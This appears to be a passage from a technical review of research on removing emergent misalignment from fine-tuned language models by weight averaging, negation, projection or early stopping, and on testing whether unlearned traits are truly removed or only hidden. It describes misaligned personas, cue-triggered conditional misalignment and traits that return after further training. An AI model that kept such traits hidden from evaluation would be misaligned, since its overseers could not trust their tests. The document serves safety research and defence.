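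A more direct test would leave the two medical adapters in place and shrink the other six. Each adapter sits in its own layer, so this would be interpolation with a separate α for each layer, like the method Lin and colleagues used after RLHF.

In the same paper, Soligo and colleagues also tested a small weight edit. They defined a misalignment direction as the average difference between the model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. In a model with one rank-one adapter, removing this direction from the activations at the adapter's layer cut misalignment by 76%. Removing it from the adapter's vector b, which changes the weights, cut misalignment by only 30%. The cosine similarity between b and the misalignment direction was 0.04. A direction that controls a trait in the activations can therefore be a poor guide to which weights produce it.

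### A persona subspace that exists before fine-tuning

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, July 2026) describes the most detailed attempt to edit out emergent misalignment. It uses an instruction-tuned ancestor, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and publicly available LoRA fine-tunes of it on bad medical, financial and sports advice.

Nadaf first runs the ancestor model, which has had no harmful training, on the same response twice, after a prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and after one that describes the speaker as cautious. Because the response is identical, the difference in activations reflects the prompt's description of the speaker. For each of four subjects, Nadaf keeps the four main directions of this difference in the residual stream, the list of 5,120 numbers that each layer takes as input and adds to.

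The directions for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. Their overlap with directions for writing style was much lower, at 0.18. Nadaf interprets the subject directions as the model's representation of what kind of author is speaking. If so, harmful training on one subject changes the presumed author, and the change appears on every subject.

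Two experiments support a causal role for these directions in misalignment. Adding them to the activations of the original model, before harmful fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while a random vector of the same size had no effect. Removing the directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing random directions instead left the rate at 27.5%.

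The removal also eliminated the narrow behavior. The model's score for giving the bad advice it was trained to give fell from 0.902 to 0.000. This score comes from the same alignment ratings as the broad measure, so any change that makes all answers seem more aligned will lower it. Nadaf therefore can't tell whether the intervention removed a misalignment structure or the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. Giving reckless advice on one subject may be part of the broad trait, in which case no edit could separate the two.

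The effect depended on when and where researchers intervened. Removing the directions from the model's activations after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of its misalignment. Blocking weight updates along the directions during training had no effect; 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% after normal fine-tuning. This fits Soligo and colleagues' finding that activation directions have low similarity to the weights that produce them.

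### Three weight edits that failed

Nadaf then tried three edits to the weights.

- To look for a separable trait, one edit took a direction for general misalignment, removed the part associated with portraying a bad author on request, and deleted what remained. The ability to portray a bad author fell by more than the general misalignment did, though the difference was within the margin of error.
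- Another edit subtracted the persona component from a misaligned model's weight update. This did not selectively reduce broad misalignment in any of the three fine-tunes.
- The last edit removed the persona directions from the columns of the matrices that write into the residual stream. Nadaf then added increasing amounts of those directions back to the activations. Misalignment returned at a dose of 0.15, the same as without the edit. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97% of what appeared lay inside the subspace that the edit had cleared.

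The second edit is closest to task-vector negation. It failed because the persona component made up only 0.3% of the update, so subtracting it left nearly all of the update in place. Averaging at α = 0.5 would remove half of the update. The result shows that the persona component was a bad estimate of the part of the update responsible for the trait, but it does not rule out that such a part exists.

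The dose test can distinguish suppression from removal only if the edited model's dose is compared with the ancestor's, because adding enough of the persona directions misaligns even the ancestor, which has had no harmful training. If misalignment returns at the same dose as in the unedited model, the edit gave the model no extra resistance. The re-extraction is stronger evidence against this edit because it shows that the network still represented the persona in the directions that were supposed to be empty.

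All three edits also used the same method to translate activation directions into weight directions. Nadaf reports that the resulting weight directions overlapped with the misalignment direction no more than expected by chance. The harmful updates are concentrated in a "write core", eight weight-space directions that the three fine-tunes share. Nadaf restricted changes to this core during training but did not edit it afterwards, so subtraction has not been tested on its most promising target.

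Results from the restriction during training give some idea of what to expect. The restriction reduced a score for broad misalignment by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for a random restriction. It also reduced a score for portraying a capable bad author from 9.31 to 3.50, while the random restriction barely changed that score.

These scores compare the log-probabilities of fixed misaligned and aligned answers, not how often the model gives misaligned answers, and they are the only evidence on the three weight edits. They also change with ordinary training. In another of Nadaf's experiments, training on harmful data from four subjects raised the log-probability of the misaligned answers by 128, but training on a matched set of harmless data raised it by 115. Judged answers separated the two kinds of training much more clearly, with 26.9% misaligned after the harmful data and 1.0% after the harmless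 data.

Nadaf concludes that cleaning up the weights after training was not a defence in any basis tried, but the study has one author and covers only one model, one size and one kind of fine-tuning. None of the edits shrinks the whole update, as interpolation does. Interpolation must eventually remove the trait, because α = 0 gives back the ancestor exactly. We can't infer from these failures how much of the narrow lesson would survive at the point where the broad trait has gone.

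### Models with the lesson but without the trait

If no model could have the narrow lesson without the broad trait, looking for a selective edit would be pointless. Training-time defences show that such models do exist. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice, using several defences:

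- A KL penalty discourages changes in the model's output probabilities relative to the ancestor's.
- A feature penalty, called LDIFS, does the same for internal activations.
- Preventive steering adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights have less reason to move that way.
- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant, for a similar reason.
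- Interleaving mixes in harmless instructions and answers, amounting to 5% of the harmful data. A selective version picks answers that misaligned models find much less likely than the aligned model does, and leaves out refusals.

The table averages the results over the four datasets.

| Defence | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, training domain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
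| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Feature penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% |
| Random interleaving | 2.2% | 35.5% |
| Selective interleaving | 1.0% | 36.3% |

Selective interleaving removed about 95% of the broad misalignment without reducing the narrow behavior that fine-tuning taught. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, it removed about 85% of the misalignment and kept about 92% of the narrow behavior. Each result comes from a single run, but the pattern held across all four datasets. This suggests that a model can learn to give reckless advice on one subject without becoming reckless in general.

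The KL penalty is the closest of these methods to interpolation, because it pulls the model back towards the original without information about which changes are harmful. It cut the broad trait by 92% and the behaviour taught directly by 46%, which is some reason to expect the broad trait to fade faster as interpolation moves the weights back. But the penalty acts on outputs, and training can find a different update in response, whereas interpolation can only shrink the update already found. As expected, the penalty also hinders learning unfamiliar skills. In an arithmetic task with the meanings of the operators swapped, models trained with it scored 0–1%, compared with 30–38% for ordinary fine-tuning.

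*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removes selected weights before harmful fine-tuning. This pruning reduced emergent misalignment, and the pruned models still learned the narrow behaviour as well as unpruned ones did. The weights selected using different harmful datasets also overlapped more with one another than with those selected using TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. These results suggest that some weights matter more for the spread of misalignment than for the narrow behaviour. However, a model pruned before fine-tuning can learn the narrow behaviour another way. Resetting the same weights after fine-tuning to their values from before it would not allow this, so it might also remove part of the narrow behaviour.

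### Projection onto the alignment vector

A related method edits the update after training. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from an alignment matrix V for each layer. This is a safety vector, by default the difference between the instruction-tuned model and its pretrained ancestor. They then project the LoRA update onto the space that V spans:

edited update = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ × original update

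The projection keeps changes to a layer's output that lie in directions alignment training also used, and discards the rest. Kaczér and colleagues cite the method as related work but leave it out of their comparison because it acts after training.

The formula suggests two problems with using the projection against emergent misalignment. First, the exact projection changes nothing if V is a square matrix of full rank, a weakness it shares with the decomposition by Damirchi and colleagues. Second, the projection ignores sign. An update equal to −0.5V would undo half of the alignment training, but the projection would keep the whole update because it lies in the space that V spans. If harmful fine-tuning works partly by reversing alignment training, the projection could preserve the part that a developer wants to remove.

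### Stopping before the trait appears

Early stopping is a simpler alternative if the model learns the intended lesson before the unwanted trait. Schreiber and Goldstein tested this in May 2026 with 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one version of each model on insecure code and another, as a control, on secure code. They counted a model as emergently misaligned if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the control on 240 unfinished sentences about subjects such as deception, violence and power.

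Only two models were misaligned in both of their runs, and three others were misaligned in one of two. For each of these seven misaligned runs, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint that did not differ significantly from the control.

| Model | Run | Last safe step, out of 40 | Share of the coding lesson learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 | 8 | 100.0% |
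| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 2 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 2 | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 28 | 87.2% |

In five of the seven cases, the model had learned at least 90% of the lesson by then. The safe step varied widely, even between two runs of the same model, so a developer has to test checkpoints instead of relying on a fixed stopping time. A non-significant difference also doesn't show that there is no difference. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained model, so some of the trait may already have been present.

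Fine-tuning on bad medical advice gave a very different result. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task, and early stopping never prevented this while preserving 90% of the task learning. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the similarity between reckless medical advice and test items about harm and safety. Some of this misalignment might not count as emergent under the stricter definition that Domingues and colleagues use.

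Fine-tuning on risky financial advice also seems to leave little room to reduce misalignment without raising the training loss. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on such advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping that some would produce a better-aligned model at an equal or lower loss. Misalignment generally rose as the loss fell. The differences they found were small and shrank as they tested more answers.

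### Is there a window on the straight line?

A good compromise at some point during training doesn't guarantee one on the straight line between the initial and final weights. Training can change direction, while every point on the line is the initial weights plus a scaled copy of the final update. But weight averages in the RLHF and image experiments did better than any checkpoint from training, so the line might also contain a good compromise where training had none.

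Kaczér and colleagues measured the rates below at α = 0 and α = 1 for Qwen2.5-7B without a defence. The other rates are a rough projection that assumes the log-odds of both behaviours change in proportion to α, as in the simplest version of the threshold theory.

| Share α of the fine-tuned model | Code: lesson | Code: broad trait | Medical: lesson | Medical: broad trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ancestor) | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
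| 0.5 | 15% | 0.6% | 5% | 1.4% |
| 0.8 | 34% | 1.9% | 24% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 2.7% | 37% | 12% |
| 1 (fine-tuned model) | 51.6% | 4.0% | 51.7% | 19.8% |

At α = 0.8, the code model would keep two thirds of the narrow behavior it was trained on and a little under half of the broad trait. The medical model would keep 46% of the narrow behavior and 37% of the trait, so the rollback would be barely selective. Code is the easier case in this projection, as it is with early stopping, but neither model has a wide window for removing the trait while keeping the narrow behavior.

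The table may underestimate how large a cut the lesson would survive. The judge counts an answer only if its alignment score falls below 30, and much of the bad advice is deliberately subtle, so a model could have learned the lesson thoroughly and still score 52%. Averaging over questions with very different rates also makes the true curves differ from the assumed ones.

A more basic reason for doubt comes from later work by Soligo and colleagues, which, according to Kaczér and colleagues, found that learning general misalignment takes a smaller weight update than learning the narrow lesson alone, and that the general solution is more stable. A purely narrow solution would therefore lie further from the ancestor, and probably in a different direction, so shrinking the general update would move the model away from it.

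Nobody seems to have published a full sweep of α between an emergently misaligned model and its instruction-tuned ancestor. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) comes nearest. It merges fine-tunes and measures how well broad misalignment survives compared with the behaviour that training targeted. In an equal average of n fine-tunes, the weights are

θ₀ + τ₁/n + τ₂/n + … + τₙ/n

so the harmful update shrinks as it would at α = 1/n, but the other updates are present as well. Merging methods designed to reduce interference did the most damage to both behaviours, and they were somewhat harder on the emergent one. That is weak support for a window, since other updates could affect either behaviour in ways that the ancestor's weights would not.

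A direct test would take little computing power because the fine-tuned models and the models they were trained from are public. It would need to measure different kinds of misaligned behaviour separately. Domingues and colleagues measured eight, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours they showed. Averaging the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of the original might therefore remove most of the toxic answers and leave the deceptive ones.

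The overall rate of misaligned answers can also miss small changes. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports advice, and 27–35% of their answers were misaligned. The paper also compared fixed pairs of answers to 50 prompts. For every model, fine-tuning had raised the relative probability of the misaligned answer in at least 49 pairs. The pairs came from the medical model's own outputs, which favours a positive result, but the relative probability also rose in nine of ten further pairs. A model partway back to its ancestor could therefore give no misaligned answers in a short test, yet still assign them a higher relative probability than its ancestor does on almost every prompt.

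## Tests of whether a trait was removed or only hidden

Two models can score the same on ordinary tests and still respond very differently to further training. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) made Llama-3.2-3B forget some of the invented authors in TOFU. With the unlearning method RMU, the edited model scored about as well as a retrained reference. Its extraction strength, which measures how much of the forgotten answers a model can still reproduce, was 0.054, against 0.064 for the reference, and its utility was 0.664, against 0.658. They then trained both models on the same mixture of forgotten and retained examples. Extraction strength rose to 0.755 in the edited model but only to 0.082 in the reference.

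Such differences are possible because many weight settings give the same outputs on a test. Suppose that a trait's strength is the product of two weights. The settings (0, 0.1) and (0, 5) both give zero, so two models with these settings would score the same on any test of the trait. If further training raises the first weight by 0.1, the trait's strength becomes 0.01 in one model and 0.5 in the other. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) similarly concludes that large networks can keep making good predictions while much of their structure changes.

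### Four ways to compare an edited model with its ancestor

**Output distributions.** An experimenter can compare the probabilities that the two models assign to possible replies, using prompts that vary in subject, wording and language. Probabilities can reveal what a count of correct answers misses. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, taught a small transformer facts about invented people, with answers from one half of the answer vocabulary, then fine-tuned it on facts about new people, with answers from the other half. At the worst point, the model recalled only 12% of the old facts, but for 86% of the old facts the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in its half.

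Prompts can also fail to reveal knowledge that remains in the weights. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent reduced a language model's score on the forgotten material from 78.9 to zero. Altered prompts, jailbreaks and worked examples in the prompt raised the score to at most 0.03, but further training raised it to 78.2.

**Unusual contexts.** A trait may appear only when a prompt contains a particular cue. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three ways to reduce emergent misalignment: mixing in harmless data, training on good answers afterwards, and inoculation prompting. The resulting models could look aligned on standard questions but show broad misalignment when a cue was present. A weight-averaged model could have the same weakness, though none of the three methods is a weight edit. Testing with cues misses any the experimenter doesn't think of, and the paper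 found that cues can be hard to predict.

**Training needed for the trait to return.** The experimenter gives the edited model and a comparison model the same further training and records how quickly the trait appears in each. The comparison is essential because a model can learn something new quickly if it has already learned something similar. The result also depends on the learning rate and the training data. A model badly damaged by the edit may also relearn slowly, so the experimenter needs control tasks to rule out damage as the cause. Nadaf's dose test of the persona directions works on a similar principle, but it changes activations instead of weights.

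**Internal representations.** The fourth test looks for the trait in the model's activations. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) recovered forgotten information by adding a direction to an unlearned model's activations, which suggests that unlearning had suppressed the information rather than removed it. However, reading activations can miss a trait that is still present. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a technique that translates intermediate activations into words did not reveal knowledge that further training could restore.

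An experimenter may also test the wrong features. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, identified a few internal features that controlled emergent misalignment and penalised their growth during fine-tuning. This reduced misalignment by up to 95%, but it returned with longer training, apparently through other features or layers, so a test of the original features alone could have missed it. A test can also wrongly suggest that a trait remains, because activations can contain information that has no effect on the model's replies. Comparing them with the ancestor's activations is useful because those may contain the same information.

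### Fast suppression and slow drift

The same distinction applies to abilities that a model seems to lose in fine-tuning. If an ability is only hidden, a small edit may bring it back. Luo, Lee and colleagues studied when a hidden ability becomes a lost one in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (2026). They pretrained a transformer with about 34 million parameters on documents in which each sentence appeared at random in English or French. They then fine-tuned the model on English alone and tracked its ability in French.

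Well before step 100, the model had almost stopped writing French. To see whether it could still represent French, Luo and colleagues compared its activations on normal French sentences with its activations on the same sentences with their words shuffled. The two sets of activations should differ if the model encodes what a sentence means, and they became much more alike only after step 100. The model's ability to use a French passage to predict the English sentence that followed also declined on this slower timescale.

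Luo and colleagues then resumed bilingual training from several points in the English fine-tune. After 100 steps of English, French recovered to the ancestor's level almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, recovery took much longer, nearly as long as it took a model that had never seen French to learn it. Both kinds of model still learned French faster than a network with random weights, because knowing English helps. Without the English-only model for comparison, that advantage could have been mistaken for leftover French.

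The pattern also appeared after fine-tuning on French alone and in experiments with English and Turkish. In Qwen2.5-Coder models fine-tuned to use one style of code formatting, the separation appeared only in some cases. The transition near step 100 is specific to this small model and its training settings, so it can't be used to predict when other models will lose an ability.

Experiments with an artificial grammar suggest why the two changes happen at different speeds. Luo and colleagues pretrained networks on the full grammar and fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. Their optimiser changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step. If the changes keep pointing the same way, a weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If their signs are random, it moves about η√t. Moving a distance d therefore takes

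d/η steps in a consistent direction, or (d/η)² steps of random drift

If the learning rate is cut to a third, a change driven by the training signal should take three times as long, and one driven by accumulated noise should take nine times as long. The time to stop using the deleted rules fit the first prediction, and the time to lose their representations fit the second. This is good evidence that the training signal suppresses the behaviour, while accumulated noise slowly erodes the representations that support it.

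These networks also show how two of the four tests can mislead. While the representations were intact, starting a text with the deleted rules almost never made the network continue using them, so a test of unusual contexts would have found little. Slow relearning doesn't prove removal either, because relearning began to slow while the representations were still intact, as longer fine-tuning made the deleted rules less and less probable. The simplest rules even took longer to relearn than a network with random weights took to learn them.

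An ability lost early in fine-tuning should be easier to restore, since the model still has the old representations and mainly needs its outputs corrected. After long drift, the model may no longer contain the ability, in which case the developer has to get it from the ancestor's weights. A proxy vector made by training the fine-tuned model on something else can't be relied on to supply it.

Averaging brings in the ancestor's weights, but undoing long drift may require a large share of them. If the length of the drift is proportional to √t, multiplying the drift by α reduces it to its length after α²t steps. If only length mattered, averaging at α = 0.5 would undo as much drift as going back to a quarter of the training time. Going from step 100,000 back to step 1,000 would require α = 0.1, which might leave little of the new skill.

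At every training step, Luo and colleagues moved the weights a tiny fraction of the way back towards the pretrained model, which is similar to averaging finished models. When the pull was strong enough, the network kept its representations of the deleted rules but still stopped using them. This is encouraging for averaging, but training could correct the new behaviour after each pull, and nothing does so after a single average at the end.

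### Removing one direction of the update

Some knowledge that seems permanently lost after fine-tuning is still mostly there but hidden. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on facts about products and their manufacturers. Its recall of older, unrelated facts fell from 87% to 55% in 400 steps and did not recover during training. They then used singular value decomposition to find the largest component of the update to each weight matrix in the transformer layers, and subtracted only that component.

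| Model after 400 steps | Old facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 55% | 100% |
| Largest component removed | 79% | 66% |
| Random component of the same size removed | 55% | not reported |

Palit and colleagues' explanation is that learning the new facts pushes the model's representations in a shared direction, towards the kind of answer those facts all require. This shift hides the old facts but largely preserves the differences between their representations. A slower change, specific to each fact, causes the lasting damage.

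The edit made the model forget a third of the new facts, but it preserved more of the old ones than stopping training earlier did. When ordinary training first reached 66% on the new facts, the model recalled 72% of the old ones, compared with 79% after the edit. The edit selectively subtracts part of the model's own update and needs no proxy vector. Palit and colleagues tested it on only one pretrained model and did not compare it with averaging, which has also beaten every saved checkpoint in some experiments.

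### Fixed corrections to the output

If fine-tuning made certain tokens (words or parts of words) too likely in every context, one fixed adjustment to the outputs would repair the damage. Yang (2026), in *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, tested this on 14 pairs of models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Most pairs consisted of a pretrained ancestor and a version trained further on instructions, mathematics or code. The correction replaces a token's score z with

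z/T + b

where b is a fixed bonus or penalty for that token and T is a temperature. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident.

Fitting a correction to web text can improve any model's predictions of web text, including the ancestor's. Yang therefore corrects both models and counts only the extra benefit to the descendant:

recovered share = 1 − (gap in loss after correction) / (gap in loss before correction)

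For example, if the ancestor's loss falls from 3.00 to 2.95 and the descendant's from 3.40 to 3.25, the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.30, so the recovered share is 25%. The table lists six of the pairs, including those with the highest recovery.

| Ancestor and descendant | Increase in loss | Recovered by token adjustments | With temperature as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B, Instruct | 0.354 | 3.9% | 35.9% |
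| OLMo-2 1B, Instruct | 0.423 | 6.0% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Instruct | 0.050 | 9.8% | 28.8% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, Instruct | 0.114 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Coder | 0.135 | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Math | 0.485 | 0.4% | 1.3% |

When Yang added a fixed bias to a simulated model, the method reversed over 90% of the damage. The low figures for real models therefore suggest that most of their forgetting depends on the context rather than being a uniform shift in the outputs. Some of the fits stopped before fully converging, so a better fixed correction might recover somewhat more.

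The larger gains with a temperature fit Hu and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning makes models overconfident, but they don't prove that overconfidence caused the loss. In another simulation, Yang damaged a model by adding random noise to its output weights, with no planted bias or change of temperature, and the combined correction still recovered 29% of the loss. The 29% is not a threshold that real models have to exceed, because that simulation had a vocabulary of only 400 tokens and adjusted all of them, while the fits to real models adjusted only the 4,096 most frequent.

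Palit and colleagues, by contrast, removed the sudden loss of old facts entirely in a small transformer by subtracting the average change in its outputs for each type of question. This need not conflict with the results above, because they built their data so that all the new answers lay in one part of the vocabulary, and they asked every question of a given type in a similar way. Web text has no such regularity, and the models Yang studied had much more varied training.

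Yang's results also don't show that averaging would recover the rest. Averaging changes how a model processes context, so it can affect losses that a fixed correction cannot. But a loss that depends on context may be hidden or eroded, and Yang's measurement doesn't distinguish the two. The results also don't show how much of the gap averaging would close before the model lost the new skill. Averages of a Qwen coding model have done worse than both of their endpoints, which is a reason not to assume that averaging would close much of it.

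### Return after unrelated training

Only a few experiments have examined what happens when training continues after negation. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) did so in two-layer networks small enough to inspect weight by weight. Each network learned to answer yes if its inputs satisfied at least one of several clauses, such as "inputs 2, 4, 5 and 12 are all on". To erase one clause, the researchers fine-tuned the network on that clause and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original network at λ = 1. They then trained the edited network only on the other clauses.

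The table shows how often the network reached 80% detection of the erased clause within 60 steps, and the median number of steps in the runs that reached it. Distillation here means training a new network from random weights to imitate the original on everything except the erased clause.

| Method of erasure | Clauses use separate inputs | Clauses share some inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Task-vector negation | 83% of runs, 14 steps | 100% of runs, 6 steps |
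| Gradient ascent | 46% of runs, 37 steps | 83% of runs, 25 steps |
| Distillation into a new network | 0% of runs | 6% of runs, 59 steps |

Negation had barely changed the direction of the weights (their cosine distance from the original was less than 0.02), so they still had most of the structure for detecting the clause, which the new network had never had.

Kodama and colleagues also compared the weight changes during recovery with those during erasure. For each neuron and clause, they split the recovery into a part parallel to the erasure and a part at right angles to it. After training on the other clauses, the parallel part averaged at least 99% of the recovery's length for the erased clause. Random movement would give an average of about 30–40% for clauses with four to eight inputs. They conclude that the weights reverse the erasure instead of drifting back by chance.

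The weights moved back along the erasure direction, but this may have a simpler explanation than a tendency to restore the original network. The inputs in a clause all play the same role, so almost any training effect would raise or lower their weights together. Clauses that nobody had tried to erase showed nearly the same parallel movement. The recovery figures also count only correct detections, which would rise if the network had become more likely to answer yes to any input.

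Other very simple models show similar effects. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025), relearning one forgotten set restored 93% of the original performance on another set in a point-classification task, and 73% in an artificial language with three tokens. Results for language models are mixed. *Beyond Forgetting* reports that training on irrelevant data did not restore forgotten knowledge, while *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on harmless data outside the target material could. In the smaller Llama model that Chen and colleagues tested, training on the retained authors alone raised RMU's extraction strength from 0.105 to 0.412, while the reference stayed at about 0.06.

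The small networks therefore show that a skill can still be easy to revive after negation, even without training on that skill, but not how often this happens in language models. That probably depends on how much the new data has in common with the erased material, which would fit the faster recovery when clauses shared inputs.

Chen and colleagues give a reason to expect negation and averaging to be fragile. Their argument, like Tang and colleagues' method, relies on the fact that training can't change a weight in a linear layer while that weight's input is inactive. An edit should therefore last longer if it changes weights that matter mainly for the forgotten material. In their experiments, a score for this selectivity predicted resistance to relearning better than the distance the weights had moved, with rank correlations of −0.78 and −0.36. Negation and averaging usually change weights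 throughout the network, including many that the model uses for ordinary text. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) similarly found that further training easily reverses changes along the main directions of a model's activations, which most unlearning methods alter.

### The missing experiment

There seem to be few, if any, published relearning tests of language models edited by negation or interpolation. The robot audit did retrain an edited policy, and its drawer skill soon returned, but that policy does not write text. The comparison by Chen and colleagues includes a retrained reference and could serve as a template, although none of the methods they tested is negation or interpolation. A suitable experiment would have four stages:

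1. Fine-tune an instruction-tuned ancestor on a mixture of wanted and unwanted examples, and train a reference from the same ancestor on the wanted examples alone. TOFU would suit this because it already has a public reference model.
2. Edit the fine-tuned model by averaging at several values of α, by subtracting a proxy vector, and by subtracting a random vector of the same length. Where possible, choose strengths at which the edited models match the reference on ordinary tests.
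3. Give every edited model, the ancestor and the reference the same further training, with the same examples in the same order and at the same learning rates. Use unrelated text in one version, more of the wanted examples in another, and a few unwanted examples in a third.
4. Measure the trait and the control tasks at regular intervals, and repeat everything with several random seeds.

The experiment needs both the ancestor and the reference because learning the wanted skill may itself make the trait easier to learn.

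A trait may return in fewer steps of further training because the edit only hid it or because its log-odds started higher, so the step count alone can't show that it was hidden. In the invented curves used earlier to explain selective averaging, the habit's log-odds are −9.6 in the ancestor and −3.0 in the averaged model at α = 0.55. If further training adds 0.1 per step to both, the habit reaches even odds after 96 steps in the ancestor and 30 in the averaged model, only because the averaged model starts closer. If the log-odds in the averaged model instead rose by 0.5 per step, the habit would reach even odds after 6 steps, and the faster rise would suggest that the edit had left intact some of the structure behind the habit.
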